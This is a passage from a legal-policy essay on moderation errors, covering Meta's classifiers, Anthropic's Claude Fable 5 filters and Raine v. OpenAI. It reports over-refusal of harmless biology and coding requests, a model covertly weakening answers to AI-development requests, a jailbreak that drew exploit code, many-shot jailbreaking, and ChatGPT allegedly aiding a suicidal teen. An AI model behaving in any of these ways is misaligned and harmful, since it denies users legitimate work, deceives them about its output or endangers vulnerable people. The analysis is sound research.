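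The usual response was fairly mild, since Instagram moved a hidden comment to the bottom of the list, where readers could still click to see it. The Intercept found hidden comments made up only of emojis, including one with three Palestinian flags. Meta confirmed that it hid the flag in some "offensive" contexts. Nobody has shown that the lower threshold caused those mistakes.

Meta separately lowered the thresholds of its graphic-violence classifier for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence that the video broke the rules was high. The Board noted that no person looked at the post at either stage. Meta restored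 the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

The lower threshold may not have caused this removal, since the classifier's confidence was high. The larger fault was that the appeal used the same classifier as the original decision, because such an appeal can't correct a known error.

Meta took one sensible interim measure by withholding strikes when its software removed a video for matching one in its banks. A mistaken removal would still take down the user's post but would not count against the account. BSR had identified wrongful strikes as a key problem in 2021. As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not returned the graphic-violence thresholds to their earlier levels.

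### More confidence before removal

In January 2025 Meta decided to rely more on users' reports to find less serious violations, while its software would keep looking for illegal and severe ones. It also decided to require more confidence before removing a post. Meta attributed these changes to the number of mistakes it was making. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

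Meta raised thresholds, required more than one layer of review for some removals, and took automated systems that made too many mistakes out of use while it worked on them. It reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

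Some of that improvement was automatic, because a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals, as Social Media Today pointed out. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% and 92%, respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

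Evidence on missed harm is mixed. Meta estimates the share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules, and for most kinds of violation it reported little change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Period | Estimated prevalence | Meta's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
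| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled, but the labelling had changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise was real. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that the January changes also affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech, so the company's stable figures may not reflect what people see.

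The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. It found that threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, after Meta began recommending more political content. Per thousand comments, threats increased from about 0.8 to 1.4, targeted hate increased by a similar proportion, and bullying did not increase. The language models that sorted the comments were only about 79% accurate, which is low for counting something this rare. The study is evidence of a moderate increase in threats and hate, much smaller than the increase in the raw counts.

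None of these figures gives separate results for Arabic or Hebrew. A global average can easily hide a bad result in one dialect. If precision were 92% for 98% of removals and 50% for the other 2%, overall precision would still be about 91%.

### What American law protects

Subsection (c)(1) of section 230 gives websites immunity for what their users post, which makes it very hard to sue Meta for failing to remove hostile comments in Hebrew. Subsection (c)(2) covers the opposite error of removing too much. It protects a service that acts "in good faith" to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that give others the technical means to block such material.

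*Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* tested how far that second protection goes. Both companies sold computer security software. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria, and its program began flagging two of Enigma's products as potentially unwanted. Enigma claimed that Malwarebytes did this to hurt a competitor. The trial court dismissed the case because of section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one in 2019. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. Malwarebytes said it flagged Enigma's products because they misled consumers, but the court could not resolve that factual dispute so early in the case.

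The exception is narrow. Enigma had alleged an improper motive, and no such motive is involved when a classifier misreads Palestinian Arabic. BSR's finding that Meta's bias was unintentional would help the company.

Users could also argue from the wording of subsection (c)(2), which protects the removal of material that the service "considers" objectionable. When Meta itself looked at the Al-Shifa video, it concluded that the video should have stayed up. If Meta knows that its classifier regularly removes posts of a kind that its own rules allow, it arguably does not consider those posts objectionable. This reading is reasonable but may rarely matter, because courts have often applied subsection (c)(1) to removals too, and that subsection does not require good faith.

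Even without section 230, a user would have to show that Meta had violated their legal rights. Meta's terms of service give it wide discretion over what it removes. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected speech under the First Amendment.

Describing a flagged item can expose a company to more legal risk than blocking it. When Enigma's case against Malwarebytes returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2023, the court let Enigma pursue a false advertising claim because Malwarebytes had called Enigma's products "malicious" and a "threat".

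### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to make mistakes but regulates how they handle those mistakes. Its duties have applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023, before Meta lowered its thresholds. The European Commission was then more worried about harmful content being missed than about content being wrongly flagged, and it formally asked Meta what it was doing to stop the spread of illegal content.

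Under EU law, a platform that removes a post or makes it less visible must give the user specific reasons and say whether it used automated tools. In 2021, Meta did not notify users when it reduced the visibility of their posts. EU law also gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. The automatic rejection in the Al-Shifa case would have violated that rule if the user had been in the EU.

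A user who loses an appeal can go to a certified dispute settlement body outside the company. The platform normally pays the fees if the user wins, but it does not have to follow the decision. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals system broke the law because users could not explain their case or submit evidence. A reviewer may need the user's explanation to understand a post in an unfamiliar dialect.

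The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools. The largest platforms must break these down by language, but only for the official languages of EU countries, which do not include Arabic or Hebrew. An Arabic speaker in Berlin can demand reasons and appeal, but has no legal right to know how often the classifier gets Arabic wrong. Users in Gaza or Tel Aviv cannot use the Act to demand reasons, appeal or learn the error rate.

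Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act. A wrongful removal is not automatically a breach, so the strongest claim over a known error is probably that the platform failed in its duty to enforce its own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. A platform that knows its classifier misreads a dialect, but neither adds human review nor raises the removal threshold, would struggle to show that it acted diligently. Regulators can also impose fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Based on Meta's 2023 revenue of $134.9 billion, the maximum fine would be about $8.1 billion.

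### What reversed decisions can show

Without error rates by language, people often rely on counts of reversed decisions. *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted between 2021 and 2025 to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group. After 7amleh intervened, Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them, or 26%. It gave no clear explanation for 642 of those reversals.

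These figures prove that Meta made hundreds of mistakes, or at least decisions it was unwilling to defend, but not that 26% of its removals of Palestinian content were wrong. That rate could be too high, because people submitted cases when they thought Meta had treated them unfairly, or too low, because Meta did not respond to 1,355 of the group's 2,828 appeals. Human Rights Watch (2023) also cautioned that the 1,050 cases in its own review were not necessarily representative.

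A reversal also does not show whether a classifier misclassified the post, a reviewer misunderstood it, or Meta changed the rule. In July 2024, for example, Meta relaxed its treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which Palestinians also use when mourning civilians. Cases involving the word then fell significantly, although Cristiano's data contained only 17 in all.

Cristiano argues that Meta's moderation became less accurate after 7 October 2023, citing a large increase in reversed decisions. A drop in accuracy would be consistent with the lower thresholds, but Meta may also have become more willing to correct itself. The comparison is also weak because the separate counts for before and after that date account for only 347 of the 926 reversals.

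A random sample of flagged and unflagged posts, labelled by people who know Palestinian Arabic, would show how often the classifier flags harmless posts and how often it misses hostile ones. Meta already checks samples of its removals, using two reviewers for some items and a third to break ties, according to its account of the precision measure. It could add reviewers who know the dialect and publish the results for it without retraining a classifier.

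## Claude Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters

Meta hid more harmless comments in October 2023 because it lowered its thresholds in an emergency. Before Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the model's safety filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It told customers so on the day of release.

Over the following months, the filters blocked ordinary questions about lab results and school biology. Researchers at Amazon also found a way to get cybersecurity help that the filters were supposed to block. The US government responded to that finding with an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline for 19 days. Customers bore most of the losses, and few of them had a strong legal claim.

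### The design at launch

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released them on the same day, but Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic thought the unrestricted model was too dangerous for general sale because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses and could help with some dangerous biological research.

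Fable 5's filters are separate, smaller AI systems. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

The filters also had a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they blocked in order to miss fewer harmful ones. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the cybersecurity margin was much larger than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches. In biology and chemistry, most requests of any kind fell back to Opus 4.8.

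The reasoning behind a safety margin can be put as a formula. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm that an answer from the stronger model would add, and c the cost to a harmless user of getting the weaker model instead. Blocking is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + H)

Suppose a fallback costs a harmless user $2 in time and quality, and answering a harmful request adds $10 million of expected damage. Anthropic should then use the fallback for any request with more than about a one in five million chance of being harmful. If the filter instead refused outright, costing the user $10, the cut-off would be one in a million. Using a fallback therefore justifies flagging more harmless requests by mistake, because each mistake costs the user less.

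The answer depends heavily on H, which nobody can measure well. A big enough imagined catastrophe will justify blocking almost anything. But H counts only added harm, so it falls to nearly zero if an attacker could get the same help from another model. Much of the dispute in June was about whether an attacker could.

Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 10,000 involved a dangerous request and the filters triggered in 5% of sessions, at most one flagged session in 500 was dangerous. The rate also varies widely between users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests by the evaluation firm Vals AI. When Vals counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,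 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

Developers who connect their own software to Claude Fable 5 have to set up the fallback to another model themselves, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Until they do, a flagged request gets no answer. The filters also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger a block with text that someone else wrote.

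### The case for releasing early

Anthropic gave its fullest defence of the broad biology filter in August, when it replaced the filter. It argued that holding Fable 5 back until the filter was better would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Releasing the model with a crude filter let people it didn't affect use the model in the meantime.

The replacement arrived about eight weeks after the launch, so the estimate was reasonable. Had Anthropic delayed the launch, the replacement might have taken longer, because Anthropic learned from live use. It required all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. A biology student whose question went to Opus 4.8 on 9 June was no worse off than on 8 June, when Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model generally available.

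But Anthropic compared only two options. It could also have opened Fable 5's biology abilities to verified doctors and researchers on the first day. At launch, it planned to start such a programme in the following weeks for a small number of researchers. It is also not obvious that a filter needs months of refinement before it can let through a question about a blood test, though Anthropic would reply that people seeking weapons disguise their requests as ordinary ones.

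Anthropic also had its own reasons to hurry. The launch came just over a week after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). That does not make the decision wrong, but the company collected revenue from an early release while blocked users bore the consequences of its caution.

The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, later told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend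 less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. Customers who can switch suppliers have some power to punish an operator for false positives, unlike the claimants in Michigan and parents in Pittsburgh.

### The August repair in biology

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had retrained the biology filter on new rules that listed harmless uses in detail. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products.

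People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework gained most, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still handed over requests that Anthropic considered dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons), such as those in virology, toxicology and molecular design. These requests went to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

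If the new filter still catches what it should, and the tests resembled real traffic, the 85% figure implies that at most about 15% of the original filter's biology fallbacks were necessary by Anthropic's later standard. It is less clear how much the new filter misses, because Anthropic said only that it would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

Total fallbacks fell by less than 85%, by an amount that depended on how people used each product. If the biology filter caused half of a product's fallbacks, the total would drop by about 43%, and if it caused a tenth, the total would drop by 8.5%. A programmer whose requests kept triggering the cybersecurity filter would have noticed no change. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services got the new filter later, because Anthropic updated its own platform first.

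In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task, which can waste a business's time. Users had also treated the old filter partly as a joke, and Constantin quotes one who said after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

A blocked user would find it hard to sue successfully. Negligence law rarely compensates customers when a product causes them only financial loss, and leaves such complaints to the contract. No statute gives people a right to accurate treatment by an AI safety filter like the one the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives them for credit reports. Knowing about an error was very damaging to TransUnion, but it matters much less for Anthropic when there is no duty to breach.

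The best available argument for liability is probably that Anthropic misled buyers. Its launch announcement praised Fable 5's "exceptional performance" in fields including scientific research, and a biologist who read only the opening might have paid for a model that would hand over most of their questions. But the announcement plainly described the biology restriction further down. Disclosing it at launch protected Anthropic from most such claims and gave biologists a fair chance to avoid the loss by not subscribing.

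### The order of 12 June

The cybersecurity filter's best-known failure was a false negative. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

The government learned of the report, and on 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

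| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Export-control order; Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |

Anthropic trained the new classifier while the model was offline. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic told customers when it announced the model's return.

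Anthropic fixed the false negative in less than three weeks, but programmers waited until September for a substantial cut in the cybersecurity filter's false positives. The difference in urgency is understandable, since the government had in effect made the first fix a condition of selling the product, and no comparable authority was pressing Anthropic on behalf of people debugging their own code.

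### Two accounts of the jailbreak's severity

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. Many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the technique had reached only the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless, and had exposed none of the abilities that made the underlying model dangerous.

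On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS wrote that the severity of the jailbreak was contested. It reported that Anthropic described a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" known to the company only from "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. CNAS also wrote that several companies besides Amazon had reportedly bypassed the safeguards, and that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. Anthropic's own timeline lists nothing between Amazon's report and the order.

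The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence in either account, because it bears directly on H, the added harm, and CNAS did no testing of its own. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what an attacker might have got by developing the technique further. Anthropic reported that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If both were that strong, the new classifier may have done more to restore access to the model than to make it safer, while subjecting programmers to false positives.

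CNAS mainly criticized the government, which had no established process for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Given the information available on 12 June, a brief suspension while experts repeated Amazon's tests could have been sensible. A 19-day suspension for all users, over help that Haiku 4.5 could also give, is much harder to defend.

Neither account mentions a victim of an attack that used the jailbreak. The documented losses came from the response to the jailbreak. Subscribers were supposed to get Fable 5 at no extra cost for 14 days, from 9 to 22 June. They got at most four days before the suspension, then seven more in July, when Anthropic let them use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to switch models overnight. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales.

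Suing the government over this would be difficult. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. Suing Anthropic would also be difficult, because under contract law a government order generally excuses a company from performing. An American customer could reply that the order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no practical way to obey it and keep serving Americans.

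That excuse normally fails if the company's own fault caused the order, so the disagreement over how serious the flaw was could matter in a contract case. If Anthropic ignored a serious flaw that it could have contained, a customer might argue that Anthropic caused the shutdown itself. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic's tests suggest, the company acted reasonably in leaving the model running while it investigated. Three days was also very little time to train and test a new classifier, though Anthropic could have switched the model off or temporarily blocked more coding requests.

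### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic had reversed one of Fable 5's restrictions before the order came. The model's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, included a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. When Fable 5 detected such a request, it would answer, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

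Critics found the paragraph within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that the limits could also make the model less helpful to people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

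By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests did. Anthropic also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One likely reason is that a visible block shows people trying to evade a filter when to rephrase. The developer Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction. Anthropic kept it, and in December Fable models still passed a narrow set of AI development tasks to another model.

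A concealed false positive is worse than an ordinary one, even if it affects very few requests. Users who see a fallback notice can rephrase, complain or take the work to another company, but those who unknowingly get a deliberately weak answer may build on it for weeks. Because they can't report the error, the developer also loses its main source of information about who is being flagged by mistake. Michigan's defective notices suppressed complaints similarly.

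Affected users had the strongest legal argument of anyone in these episodes. They paid for Fable 5 and received something worse without being told at the time, and American consumer protection laws generally forbid omissions that mislead buyers about something important. Anthropic could respond that it disclosed the practice, but one paragraph in 319 pages is poor notice to someone in the middle of a project. It could also argue that its terms forbade some of this work, so a cancer researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake would have a stronger claim than a customer who broke those terms.

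Howard's criticism suggests another argument, based on *Enigma*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a security company that had allegedly blocked a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. A competing AI developer could similarly allege that Anthropic had weakened Claude's answers to hold back a rival. Anthropic said it aimed to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms, so the parties would dispute its motive.

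In any case, a user would have difficulty proving that Anthropic's system had weakened an answer. Only Anthropic could readily tell which answers were affected, and it planned to delete the traffic after 30 days, with few exceptions. A user who first suspected a weakened answer in August would probably have been too late to obtain evidence, unless Anthropic kept a separate record of each intervention.

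### Version 5.1 and the price of a refusal

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, partly in response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, though that figure probably includes the August repair again. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would see about 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity filter. A new verification programme would also let scientists use Mythos 5.1's biology abilities.

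Some of the improvement came from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block. Anthropic said in the Fable 5.1 system card that it now allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. The filter no longer has to catch those requests, so the number of flags can fall even if the filter gets no better at telling good requests from bad.

The system card also defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that the filter blocks as part of its safety margin does not count as one. This explains how Anthropic could report both a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. But in its August announcement, Anthropic had counted harmless requests in the margin as false positives. A customer comparing the two documents could easily be misled, and a regulator that required companies to report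 error rates would first have to settle the definition.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their benchmark scores gives a cleaner measure of how much the filters still reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity filter interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

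The table below shows how the restrictions had changed by December. The last column shows whether Anthropic charges for a request that a filter stops before the model starts answering.

| Kind of request | At launch in June | By December | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Fallback to Opus 4.8 for most requests | Fallback to Opus 5, for a large share of dual-use biology | Yes |
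| Frontier AI development | Hidden weakening of answers | Visible fallback to Opus 5 | Yes |
| Distillation | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning refused with no fallback | Yes |

Anthropic says it charges for some refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, since an attacker may need thousands of attempts to get through. It chose the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes, which is a sensible way to limit the unfairness, but harmless users still pay when the filter refuses them by mistake. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), sending a 100,000-token document would cost about $1 even if the filter refused it. If Opus then answers, the customer pays for that separately, less a credit for part of the extra processing.

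Most people with a complaint about Fable 5's filters cannot show that they lost a definite sum, but a customer charged for a wrongful refusal can. Whether the customer could recover the money would depend on the contract. The amount is trivial for one person, and Anthropic could remove the grievance at little cost by refunding charges whenever it confirms that a block was a mistake. Attackers would gain little from this rule because their requests would not qualify for refunds.

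### The pause in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable.

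Anthropic faced much the same choice in June, when it was anxious to avoid a delay and released the model with an overly broad filter. This time it accepted the delay. The two decisions are consistent if the newer models are more dangerous, because blocking more requests can make up for a weak filter only to a point. Each time the filter is broadened, it blocks more harmless work, and a determined attacker may still find a jailbreak. Eventually, the filtered model is not much more useful than its predecessor.

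The pause also shifts some of the burden from biologists and security researchers, whom a broad filter affects most, to every potential customer and to Anthropic's own revenue. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Would-be customers have no claim, since a company generally has no duty to supply a product it has not yet agreed to sell.

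Someone harmed by an attacker whose request the filters missed has no contract with Anthropic and no chance to read its disclosures. They may also suffer physical injury or property damage, which courts compensate more readily than other losses. Amodei accepted, in an essay passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not shield them. A victim would still have to prove that the model's help made a difference, and a developer would contest this with comparisons to weaker models like the one Anthropic made. But after November, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that holding a model back until its filters improve is too great a burden.

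## Raine v. OpenAI and safeguards that weaken in long chats

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the failure to block harmful requests, whereas Claude Fable 5's filters caused losses mainly by blocking harmless ones. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He took his own life on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court.

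OpenAI acknowledged in a statement the same day that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Few developers have admitted a known error so plainly. The admission does not settle the case, because it came more than four months after Adam's death and may not describe what went wrong in his conversations.

### Allegations and admissions

The Raines give their fullest account in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, drew Adam away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for self-harm. By their count, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three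 a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

The Raines present these scores as records OpenAI's systems made at the time. But OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the lawyers could have produced the scores by running Adam's chat logs through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, not what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's internal records should show whether its systems produced the scores at the time.

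OpenAI set out its position mainly in its August statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), and in a court filing of 25 November, which Claims Journal describes in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

| Point | What the Raines allege | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm flags | Classifiers flagged 377 messages, but nothing stopped the conversations | Classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe content is, so some gets through |
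| Long conversations | OpenAI knew its safeguards weakened and hid it | Safeguards can be less reliable, as it learned "over time" |
| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange | ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times |
| Human review | OpenAI could have sent his messages to a person | A team reviews threats to other people |
| Cause of death | ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor | ChatGPT did not cause it |

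No court is known to have made findings on any of these points.

### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to point people to crisis hotlines, and it uses separate classifiers to check the replies. In its August statement, OpenAI admitted weaknesses in both safeguards, but it linked only the weakness in training to the length of a conversation. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later.

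OpenAI said that parts of the safety training "may degrade" but did not explain why. The likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. In a long conversation, most of that text is the user's messages and the model's own replies, and the model tends to continue in the same tone. If its safety training used mostly short examples, that training also included few cases of refusing after hundreds of sympathetic replies. Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) demonstrated a related effect. When a prompt contained invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, the model became more likely to answer another as the number of exchanges increased.

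Heavy users would face more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 messages about self-harm, independently each time. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in n messages is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 26% after 300 messages and 95% after 3,000. The Raines say Adam sent more than 300 messages on one day in his final weeks, though not all were about self-harm.

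Single-question tests miss both effects. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions seeking self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it on conversations with several turns. The tests used different material, so length may not explain the whole gap. The 73.5% score appeared in an August 2025 document about GPT-5, after Adam's death. The Raines will need to find out whether OpenAI had seen similar results earlier.

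### Detecting a risk and acting on it

A classifier's score is only useful once the operator has decided how to respond to it. ChatGPT could show a crisis message, refuse one request or end the conversation, and OpenAI could alert a parent, a trained reviewer or the police. Each response does some harm if the classifier flags a conversation by mistake, and a few can do harm even when the flag is correct.

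By August 2025, besides the hotline referrals, OpenAI used classifiers to block replies that broke its rules, with stricter protection for minors, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions. If the system detected someone planning to hurt others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the user or contact the police. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Its statement did not mention a similar review for those cases.

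The Raines compare this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to reproduce protected text. The comparison is a weak argument for ending conversations, because wrongly refusing someone a song lyric does little harm, while cutting off a suicidal person might leave them more isolated. It better supports refusing to discuss suicide methods, which ChatGPT can do while continuing the conversation.

A cheaper measure would have been to count flags over time. If the Raines' figures reflect live scores, a rule that sent any minor's account with ten flags in a week to a trained reviewer would have caught the escalation before April, without retraining anything. The Raines say ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. Counting flags would have made single misses matter less. By the Raines' account, the classifier gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, despite months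 of warnings. OpenAI would have had to pay the reviewers, users would have lost some privacy, and most of the people flagged would not have been in immediate danger.

Human review doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. If they are right, the classifier worked and the failure came after the account was flagged.

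### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model earlier in August 2025. It said the new model reduced unsatisfactory responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25%. In September it said it would begin sending some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. This fallback moves flagged users to a more capable model, whereas Anthropic's moves them to a less capable one.

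After the lawsuit, OpenAI also introduced parental controls. Carrier Management (2025) reports that parents can receive alerts if ChatGPT flags a teenager as possibly in distress, although the Raines complain that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. Their objection that the controls are optional is stronger, because a parent who suspects nothing has little reason to turn them on.

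In October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of responses to suicide-related test conversations, up from 77%, and was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 responses. The admitted weakness had improved within about two months, but OpenAI defined what counted as a good response, and 9% of responses to the suicide-related test conversations still fell short.

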